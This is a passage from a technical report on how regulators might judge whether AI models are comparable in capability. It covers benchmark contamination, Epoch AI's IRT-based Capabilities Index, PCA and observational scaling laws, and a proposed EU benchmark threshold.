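Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice without knowing more. The preparation also moved models in the rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21 places.

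The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that newer and older models were equally capable, or that the original scores were false. A newer model really could answer more multiple-choice questions as released, while the fine-tuned scores show what each model could do after a small amount of extra training. Anyone with modest resources can give an open-weight model that training, so the fine-tuned scores may matter more to a regulator.

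Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar patterns on five other benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the method is hard to apply to today's frontier models because the assessor needs permission to fine-tune a closed model and enough suitable practice material, which may not exist for long agent tasks. Asking the same questions in a second format is an easier check. If a small model matches the frontier model only in the familiar format, the match is weak evidence of general capability.

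### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark with difficult, unleaked questions can still be a poor guide to the work it is supposed to represent. In the October results, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. A solution passes that test if it satisfies a set of automatic checks. On FrontierCode 2.0, graders also judge whether the software's maintainer would accept the change, and the best open-weight model scored 28%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. The stricter standard may not be the whole reason for the difference, because the tasks and scaffolds differ too. But an assessor who used only Terminal-Bench would have concluded that an open-weight model was the best at coding.

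Realistic work is hard to grade because someone has to decide what counts as good. On AA-Briefcase, language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do much of the grading. Artificial Analysis samples from this panel of three to reduce any preference for a judge's own model family. A model from another company could still be at a disadvantage if all three judges score a certain style higher, so a regulator would want human experts to check a sample of the judgements.

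An average can also hide how differently two models behave. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. The newsletter Interconnects argues against averaging because one dramatically different result can disappear in the combined score. It also expressed doubt that open models were closer to the frontier than ever, and called it more likely that the Artificial Analysis index was somewhat unrepresentative.

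Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for different professions, with weights based on how often each capability appears in that field's work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. A small model could therefore be comparable to a frontier model for an accountant but not for a physicist. If a law depends on whether two models are comparable in general capability, it has to specify how much each kind of work counts or require the smaller model to come within the margin in every category.

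## Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages can mislead when models have taken different tests. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating together how difficult the tests are and how able the test-takers are. Epoch AI applies it to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability.

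### Putting different tests on one scale

The equation behind the index, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model's capability is its ECI, and a benchmark's difficulty is on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point.

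Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 has a predicted ARC-AGI score of logistic(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = logistic(0.966) ≈ 72%.

| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
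|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI prints 25% for the top right cell, presumably because it used an unrounded slope. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better near its own difficulty, but WeirdML separates them better far above that level. For example, models at 170 and 175 have expected scores of 99.4% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, but 88% and 91% on WeirdML.

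The method can compare models that took different tests only if other models took both. Suppose a small model took only an easy test, a frontier model took only a hard one, and a third model scored 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model's capability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 20 points harder. If the small model scored 88% on the easy test, its capability is 20 points above that test's difficulty, which puts it level with the hard test's difficulty. It is therefore as capable as the frontier model if the frontier model scored 50% on the hard test.

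The comparison is only as reliable as the scores of the models that connect the tests. If the third model had memorised some of the easy questions and scored 88% instead of 73%, the easy test would seem 10 points easier than it is. The small model would then appear 10 points weaker than the frontier model, although neither had changed. In the real index, many models connect the benchmarks, which limits how much any one of them can distort the comparison.

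### Why the scale needs anchors

Capability and difficulty enter the equation only through the difference between them. The expected scores would all stay the same if 100 were added to every capability and every difficulty, or if all of them were multiplied by 10 and every slope were divided by 10. The data therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is.

Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C. A gap of 5 points is a quarter of the distance between those two models. If they were set at 0 and 100 instead, the same gap would be 25 points, so a law that set a margin of "5 ECI points" would need to specify the anchors.

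Anchoring also affects the uncertainty intervals. The two anchor models have none, because their positions are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its position relative to the anchors. To compare two non-anchor models, an assessor needs the uncertainty of the gap between them.

### The Rosetta Stone fit and time horizons

The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because such models provide little information about how the benchmarks compare.

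Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which the language test WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 ECI points.

Ho and colleagues checked the fit by predicting each score from the model's estimated capability and the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The difficulty estimates are less reliable for new benchmarks that every model almost completely fails, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how difficult these are.

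They also compared their scale with METR's time horizons. This provides a partly independent check, because human working time determines the difficulty of METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and kept the rest for validation. R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The relation was

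time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This means a 5-point ECI lead goes with a time horizon a little more than twice as long. A regulator could use this to explain a 5-point margin to people who don't know the index. The relation comes from models released by November 2025, so it may not hold for today's leading models.

Time horizons could also serve as the capability scale, and hours are easier to understand than ECI points. But METR's tasks cover a narrower range of work than Epoch AI's benchmarks. A model could match the frontier on long software tasks and fall well short on scientific knowledge, or the reverse. Time horizons are therefore better as a check on a broad index than as a replacement for it in a law about general capability.

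### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index. Previously, it found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores, then calculated uncertainty intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for all of these quantities together. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

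Epoch AI begins by treating every capability and difficulty within a wide range as equally plausible. It then describes how far real scores scatter around the expected score:

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √[expected score × (1 − expected score)]

Each benchmark has its own noise level, estimated from the data. If the level is 10 points, scores should typically differ by about 10 points from an expected score of 50%, but by only about 6 points from an expected score of 90%.

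A computer program next draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, choosing values more often when they explain the observed scores better. A model's ECI is its average capability across these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The same draws give the probability that one model is more capable than another:

probability that A exceeds B = draws in which A's capability is higher ÷ all draws

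Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which would correspond to about 2,880 of the standard fit's 4,000 draws. The probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 is 99%. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

For a legal decision, the assessor can instead count the draws in which the small model is no more than 5 points below the reference model. The share of draws that meet this condition is the probability that the small model is comparable. A regulator who would cover any model with more than a 20% chance of being comparable could apply that threshold directly to this share. Counting draws also correctly handles errors shared by both models. If a benchmark's difficulty is too low in one draw, both models' estimated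 capabilities shift together, so the gap between them changes much less.

The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the estimates. On ARC-AGI, a model with an expected score of 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a model with an expected score of 99% is only 22 points above it. Results from other benchmarks reduce the effect on the overall estimate, but an assessor should try several cut-offs for any model with perfect scores.

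### The index applied to real models

On 1 September 2026, before the change of method, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index with an ECI of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a small model with 3 billion active parameters, scored 145.0 (142.1 to 148.1). The gap was 17.5 points, so the two were clearly not comparable under a 5-point margin. But Qwen roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the index a year before Qwen's release in April 2026, so a definition of the frontier with a one-year lag might have included Qwen at release. The leader has since moved further ahead, and Bogaart and colleagues give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

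In the same data, DeepSeek-V3 had an ECI of 133.1, with an interval from 128.6 to 135.6. The table compares it with three models that were available when it came out in December 2024. The intervals for the differences in ECI are approximate because the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and symmetrical.

| Reference model | Reference model's ECI | DeepSeek-V3's lead | 90% interval for the lead | Within 5 points? |
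|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | +4.2 | −0.5 to +8.8 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | −1.2 | −6.8 to +4.5 | Undecided |
| o1 | 142.7 | −9.6 | −13.3 to −5.8 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 was at least comparable to Llama 3.1 405B, despite using much less training compute. It was not comparable to the reasoning model o1, released nine days earlier. If "the most advanced" models in the AI Act means the single best one, DeepSeek-V3 did not match it. If the phrase also includes the best models that answered without long reasoning, the evidence is inconclusive.

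None of these estimates uses training compute, release dates or developers' names, so the index is suitable for checking how well compute serves as a proxy for capability. The check would be partly circular if the index were built on the assumption that larger training runs produce better models.

A model's score can change even if nobody tests it again, because each update fits all the models and benchmarks together. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that scores may shift slightly as a result. Lee gave Astra an overall score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Bogaart and colleagues later gave it 169. New results and the change of method could both have contributed. A shift of 3 points is more than half of a 5-point margin, so a legal test would have to specify the data and the version of the method beforehand. The gap between two models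 may change less than either score. In an earlier fit with 147 models, DeepSeek-V3 led Llama 3.1 405B by 4.3 points, almost the same as in September.

### Weights that nobody chose

IRT doesn't require anyone to set benchmark weights, but some benchmarks still affect a model's capability estimate more than others. In the middle of the curve, a score's influence grows roughly with the square of the benchmark's slope and shrinks with the square of its noise. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would count about seven times as much as a WeirdML score for a model near their common difficulty.

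The fit gives more influence to benchmarks whose results correlate strongly with the others. That is reasonable if the aim is to estimate what the benchmarks have in common, but a benchmark that measures an important and unusual skill may have little effect on the index. A regulator who cares about that skill would need to test it separately.

Splitting a benchmark in two increases its influence, because the method treats each score as separate evidence. Suppose a model's coding score on its own points to an ECI of 160, and three other tests each point to 148. If the four are equally informative, the combined estimate is 151. Splitting the coding test into halves that are each as informative as the whole raises the estimate to 152.8. It also narrows the interval by about a tenth, although the model has answered no new questions.

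Smaller halves would be somewhat noisier, which would reduce the effect. But much of the noise comes from a model being unusually good or bad at a type of task, and both halves would share that noise. Ho and colleagues estimate a separate difficulty for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which helps distinguish strong models but can also give mathematics more influence. An assessor should group related tests before fitting the index and check whether this changes the verdict.

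Missing scores can introduce bias too. IRT can compare models that were given different tests, but it assumes that the choice of tests doesn't depend on how well a model would have done on them, beyond what its capability predicts. A developer that publishes only its best results breaks this assumption. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick scores and that relying on their reports alone could bias the index. It also uses results from its own tests and from benchmark creators. For a legal decision, the assessor should run every chosen test on both models and use the wider data only to estimate the tests' difficulties and slopes.

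### More than one ability

A single number can't show that two models are good at different things. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that AI capabilities don't reduce cleanly to one number, and say they chose this statistical model for its simplicity. In a later summary, Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" at combining benchmarks.

A single score can hide differences in specific skills. When Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, Astra led by 2 points overall, 166 to 164. On Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering, however, Astra trailed by 3 points, 164 to 167. It scored 170 on the mathematics index. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI similarly found, across many models, that benchmark scores contained a second component besides general capability. He called this second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored high on it.

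Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities:

expected score = logistic(a₁ × ability₁ + a₂ × ability₂ + … − difficulty)

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on measure how much each ability matters for a benchmark. In this form, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That may suit a test in which a model can solve problems in several ways, but it is less suitable for a task that needs both scientific knowledge and working code.

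A version of the index with four abilities separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. It predicts held-out scores better than a single-ability version does. It also accounts for the fact that most people do very well on abstract puzzles and hardly better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. A single scale can't account for this because it ranks people and models in the same order on every test.

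The extra abilities are hard to estimate. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the average model had about seven benchmark scores, or fewer than two for each of four abilities. The four-ability version yields a single set of axes only with added assumptions, such as that later models in a family tend to be better than earlier ones. Even then, some runs place older models differently. Assuming that newer models are better might be acceptable for forecasting, but a developer could fairly object if that assumption helped decide whether its new model was subject to a law.

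A more practical approach is to use the overall index and a few narrower ones, such as those for mathematics and software, and check the margin on each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also mentions plans to let users choose their own set of benchmarks.

### When a test favours one family of models

Psychologists call it differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of getting the same question right. An arithmetic question about cricket scores, for instance, might be easier for pupils who know the game. Families of AI models can differ in the same way because each developer has its own training data and priorities.

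For example, the five models below had nearly equal ECIs in one of Epoch AI's earlier data sets. They answered OTIS Mock AIME, a test based on a mathematics competition for American school pupils, without extended reasoning.

| Model | ECI in that fit | Score on OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136.3 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 136.2 | 38% |
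| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 38% |

The two Claude models did 9 to 16 points worse than the others. Luck may account for part of the difference, since the test is short and there are only five models. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, by contrast, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its estimated capability and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. They consider this weak evidence that developers are optimising for different skills.

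An assessor can measure the effect by adding a term to the equation:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty − shift))

The shift is the extra difficulty of a particular test for a particular model family. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a shift of 5 points would lower an expected score of 50% to 38%. An assessor who chose mostly tests with such a shift would underestimate the whole family.

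The calculation can't reveal a bias that affects every test equally. If all the tests were 5 points harder for one family, the scores would be the same as if its models were 5 points less capable. To tell the two apart, the assessor needs some tests known to be fair to both families.

The statistics also cannot determine whether a shift is unfair. A low score reflects a real limitation if the model is weak at mathematics, but it is less informative about general capability if the model has had little practice with multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the question format and by giving all the models the same practice. An assessor could also refit the index, leaving out each benchmark in turn. If removing one benchmark moves the small model from one side of the margin to the other, that benchmark needs closer examination.

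### Answers to individual questions

Exam boards usually apply IRT to individual questions, whereas the ECI uses each model's average on a whole benchmark. The average can hide large differences in capability. On a benchmark where half the questions have a difficulty of 130 and the other half 170, all with a steep slope of 0.5, a model at 140 would get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, for a score of 49.7%. A model at 160, 20 points higher, would score 50.3%.

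A single S-curve can't describe this benchmark, because the true curve is flat in the middle. An assessor who had the answers to individual questions could see that the benchmark hadn't tested either model near its own level, and could add questions of medium difficulty.

Question-level data also help identify faulty questions. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones, the answer key may be mistaken. When a model fails easy questions but answers several much harder ones correctly, the hard ones may have leaked into its training data.

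The test can be shorter as well. In the usual two-parameter version of IRT, the information that a question provides is

information = slope² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. With equal slopes, a question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right is worth about five questions that it has a 95% chance of getting right. Choosing questions near both models' levels would let a regulator keep more of its private questions unused.

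The main obstacle is that there are too few models to test. An exam board can estimate a question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of pupils. A benchmark of 198 questions requires estimating a difficulty and a slope for each question, or 396 parameters in all, and 50 models would provide only 9,900 answers, or 25 per parameter. The models also aren't fully independent, since many come from the same family or learned from the same teacher model. Developers often publish only total scores, so the regulator would have to run many of the tests itself.

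### Equal steps on the scale

The 5-point gap between 130 and 135 on the ECI may not represent the same difference in ability as the gap between 170 and 175, because general capability has no natural unit like the degree or the metre. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step on the ECI comes from the choice of the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, rising from 50% to 73% takes 10 ECI points, and so does rising from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores just as well but make one of these steps larger than the other.

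The essay compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention. It also notes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. The larger worry is that the ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the data could still rank the models but not show how far apart they are.

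The same problem is easier to see with time horizons. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with capability on Ho and colleagues' scale, so steady progress on the ECI becomes repeated doubling in hours. According to the essay, if hours were the right unit of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

The margin for calling two models comparable has to be interpretable near the reference model's score, but ECI points don't have to represent equal steps in capability along the whole scale. An assessor could convert the margin into expected benchmark scores near that level. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 145 to 150 on the ECI adds 24 percentage points to the expected score, while a rise from 170 to 175 adds less than half a percentage point. The assessor could also express the margin as a length of time. The leading ECI score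 has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 5 points is roughly four months of progress.

The ECI can't guarantee that a one-point increase represents the same gain in capability everywhere on its scale. This would matter much more for a limit on capability growth, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, than for judging whether two models are equally capable.

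## Principal components and observational scaling laws

Principal component analysis (PCA) turns many benchmark scores into one number, as item response theory does, but with simpler arithmetic. The number is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights calculated from those scores. Within a family of similar models, this number rises steadily with training compute, so an assessor can express a model's capability as an amount of compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues based their proposal to the European Commission on this method.

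### How principal component analysis works

PCA starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst usually converts each column to z-scores, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. A component is then a weighted sum of the z-scores:

component score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + wₙ × zₙ

The squares of the weights add up to 1. The first principal component uses the weights that make the models' totals vary the most. The second does the same for the variation that remains, and so on.

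If benchmark scores rise and fall together, the first component accounts for most of the variation. If every pair of n benchmarks had the same correlation r, its share would be

share = [1 + (n − 1) × r] ÷ n

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The first principal component would account for about 75% of the variation if every pair had that correlation, and 6% if the benchmarks were unrelated.

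A large first component shows that benchmark scores are correlated, but not why. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may work separately on many unrelated skills because customers want them all. The scores would look similar in either case. But if the skills are separate, a developer could train a small model on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks and leave its other skills weak.

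PCA also has two disadvantages compared with item response theory. It needs a complete table, so the analyst has to fill any gaps with estimates. It also treats a rise from 50% to 60% like a rise from 89% to 99%, although the second may be much harder to achieve.

### Capability and compute within a family

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together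 for about 97%.

The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, so the researchers interpreted it as general capability. Within each family, it followed a straight line:

capability = slope × log₁₀(training compute) + intercept

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about the same amount of capability. The fit was close (R² above 0.9), but the lines differed between families because some developers got more capability from the same compute. This relationship is an observational scaling law because it comes from existing public models and requires no new training.

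To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how 30 larger models would do on other tasks. Predictions from the first three components were generally much more accurate than predictions from compute. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that didn't exist yet. By September they had 20 new models to check, including Llama 3.1 405B, and most of the predictions were accurate.

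### Converting a score into compute

The straight line also works in reverse. An assessor can take a model's capability and calculate how much compute a reference family would have needed to reach it:

log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (capability − intercept) ÷ slope

Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference family. Their full method combines three components, weighted according to the task they want to predict. A simpler version, using the plain average of the seven benchmark scores in their published table, shows how the conversion works for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

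1. Llama 2 7B took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train and averages 53.7%. Llama 2 70B took ten times as much and averages 66.5%. The slope is therefore 12.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute.
2. Phi-2 averages 59.1%, which is 5.4 points above Llama 2 7B.
3. Dividing 5.4 by 12.8 gives 0.42, and 10 to the power of 0.42 is about 2.6.
4. Phi-2's equivalent compute is 2.6 × 8.4 × 10²², or about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

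Phi-2 thus performs like a Llama 2 model trained with ten times as much compute. Some of that advantage comes from how compute is counted, because Phi-2 was trained partly on text that another model generated, and its training compute excludes the compute used to generate that text.

The answer depends heavily on the benchmarks:

| Score used | Llama 2 7B | Phi-2 | Llama 2 70B | Phi-2's equivalent compute | Multiple of its actual compute |
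|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | 53.7% | 59.1% | 66.5% | 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 43.8% | 57.9% | 69.8% | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 13 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77.7% | 74.9% | 87.3% | 4.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 49.4% | 29.9% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 510 |

Judged on HumanEval alone, Phi-2 would be above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate is an extrapolation, because no Llama 2 model scored nearly as high or used nearly as much compute.

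The result also depends on which model family is the reference. Phi-2's MMLU score falls between those of two models in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, which corresponds to about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP of training compute in that family. That is 3.3 times Phi-2's actual compute, compared with 13 times when Llama 2 is the reference.

The multiple can also change with scale. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Qwen1.5 4B matches the MMLU score of a hypothetical Llama 2 model trained with 4.5 times as much compute, but Qwen1.5 72B matches one trained with only 1.2 times as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows for such changes by defining the gain from a better training method as a function of compute.

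A law could use equivalent compute to extend a compute threshold to efficient models, but it would have to specify the reference family and the benchmarks. An assessor who only wants to compare two models can compare their component scores directly, without converting them to equivalent compute.

### What later studies add

Later work supports the idea that a component score predicts performance better than compute does. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used 38 models to predict scores on benchmarks left out of the PCA. The typical error was 6.8 points with the first component, 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) studied language models extended to handle images. Replacing model size with a component-based score cut the average prediction error across two families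 from 0.038 to 0.009.

The first component may not measure capability itself. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a proxy for model size, and that PCA overfits the chosen benchmarks because it ignores measurement error. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. This model predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

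Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar problem with release dates. Across 96 recent model configurations, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in 12 benchmarks. In a related factor analysis, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Because newer models are better at most things, tests of quite different skills can appear to measure one ability.

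The number of components that matter may also depend on which models are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) also found one dominant dimension across a full population of models, but about three to five among the strongest. Weak models do worse than strong ones on nearly everything, whereas the strongest models differ mainly in which tasks they do well. A legal test has to separate models near the frontier, where a single score omits the most information about how they differ.

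In Zhu's prediction test, several factors also predicted held-out benchmarks better than a single index did, though the advantage was modest and reversed with some prediction methods. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation among 84 recent models on the benchmarks they shared. *AI Cartography* (2026) warns that a scaling curve for an average score can predict that average well and still mislead about a specific skill.

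*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses thousands of models to draw a curve that about 98% of them fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reaches 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. The curve stayed stable over time on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding it on mathematics. An assessor could use such a curve to flag models that score far above it for their declared compute.

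In the same study, the first three principal components accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute. A compute threshold may therefore track general capability fairly well while missing differences in particular skills.

### The proposal to the European Commission

Hobbhahn and colleagues use the first component to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities, a term defined in Article 3(64) of the AI Act. The regulator would keep a table of models and scores, calculate the weights, and set the threshold at the score of a reference model. Any model that scored at least that high would count as having high-impact capabilities.

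They suggest five rules for choosing benchmarks:

- Researchers and companies should generally accept the benchmark. More than 100 citations would be one sign of this.
- It should measure general capabilities or add a skill that the other benchmarks miss.
- It must not be saturated, meaning that the three best models score within 1 percentage point of the maximum.
- It should be public if developers are to test their own models, although the regulator could also keep hidden questions.
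- It should be cheap to run. As a rough guide, a test is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days.

The proposed set has six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 (the hardest problems in MATH), HumanEval, 50 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, and a reduced version of MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. The trial used only the first four, so it included no agent tasks.

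To save money, developers would test their models in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next stage would require at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that passed would take the remaining tests and receive a combined score. These thresholds are illustrative. They would stop 19 of the trial's 33 models at the first stage and three more at the second, if a model must pass both second-stage tests. Llama 3.1 405B would be one of the three, because it scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond.

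Testing in stages saves work, but one bad result can end the assessment. DeepSeek-R1, which kept running out of tokens, would have failed at the first stage. A developer could also avoid the remaining tests by making its model do badly on MMLU-Pro alone.

The regulator would update the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months. It would set the new threshold between the weakest model it considered among the most advanced and the strongest of the others. It would therefore have to decide which models belong to the leading group before the formula could separate them. Each update would also change the scale, because the means, standard deviations and weights depend on the models in the table. To tell whether a model had improved between updates, an assessor would have to score both versions with the same formula.

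### The formula

The trial produced this formula, with each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because its scores vary least between models. After the scores are standardised, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro.

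For GPT-4o, the illustrative reference model, the calculation is

3.27 × 0.439 + 2.60 × 0.735 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

The published score is 0.99, and rounding in the formula explains the difference. The table gives published scores for GPT-4o and some of the other models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score | At or above the line? |
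|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Reference |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 | No |
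| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 is clearly above the capability line set by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B is clearly below it, the opposite of where they fall on the European compute threshold. But Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference by July 2025. If o1-preview were the reference, DeepSeek-V3 would also be below the line.

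Converting these scores into equivalent compute would give extreme results. The line through the two larger Llama 3.1 models implies that Llama would need about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3's combined score, around 80 times what the 405B model used. With MMLU-Pro alone, the figure is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three times what the 405B model used. Both results put DeepSeek-V3 above the 405B model, but neither reliably measures the gap.

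PCA contributes little here. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simplified version that could weight each benchmark at 25%. A plain average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o and is easier to explain to a developer or a court.

### Models close to the line

Mistral Large is only 0.051 below GPT-4o. GPQA-diamond has a multiplier of 3.27, so a rise of 1.6 points on that test would close the gap, and a rise of 2 points, or four more correct answers out of 198, would put Mistral Large above the line. The sampling error of its GPQA-diamond score is about 3.5 points, so its classification could easily depend on which questions were in the test.

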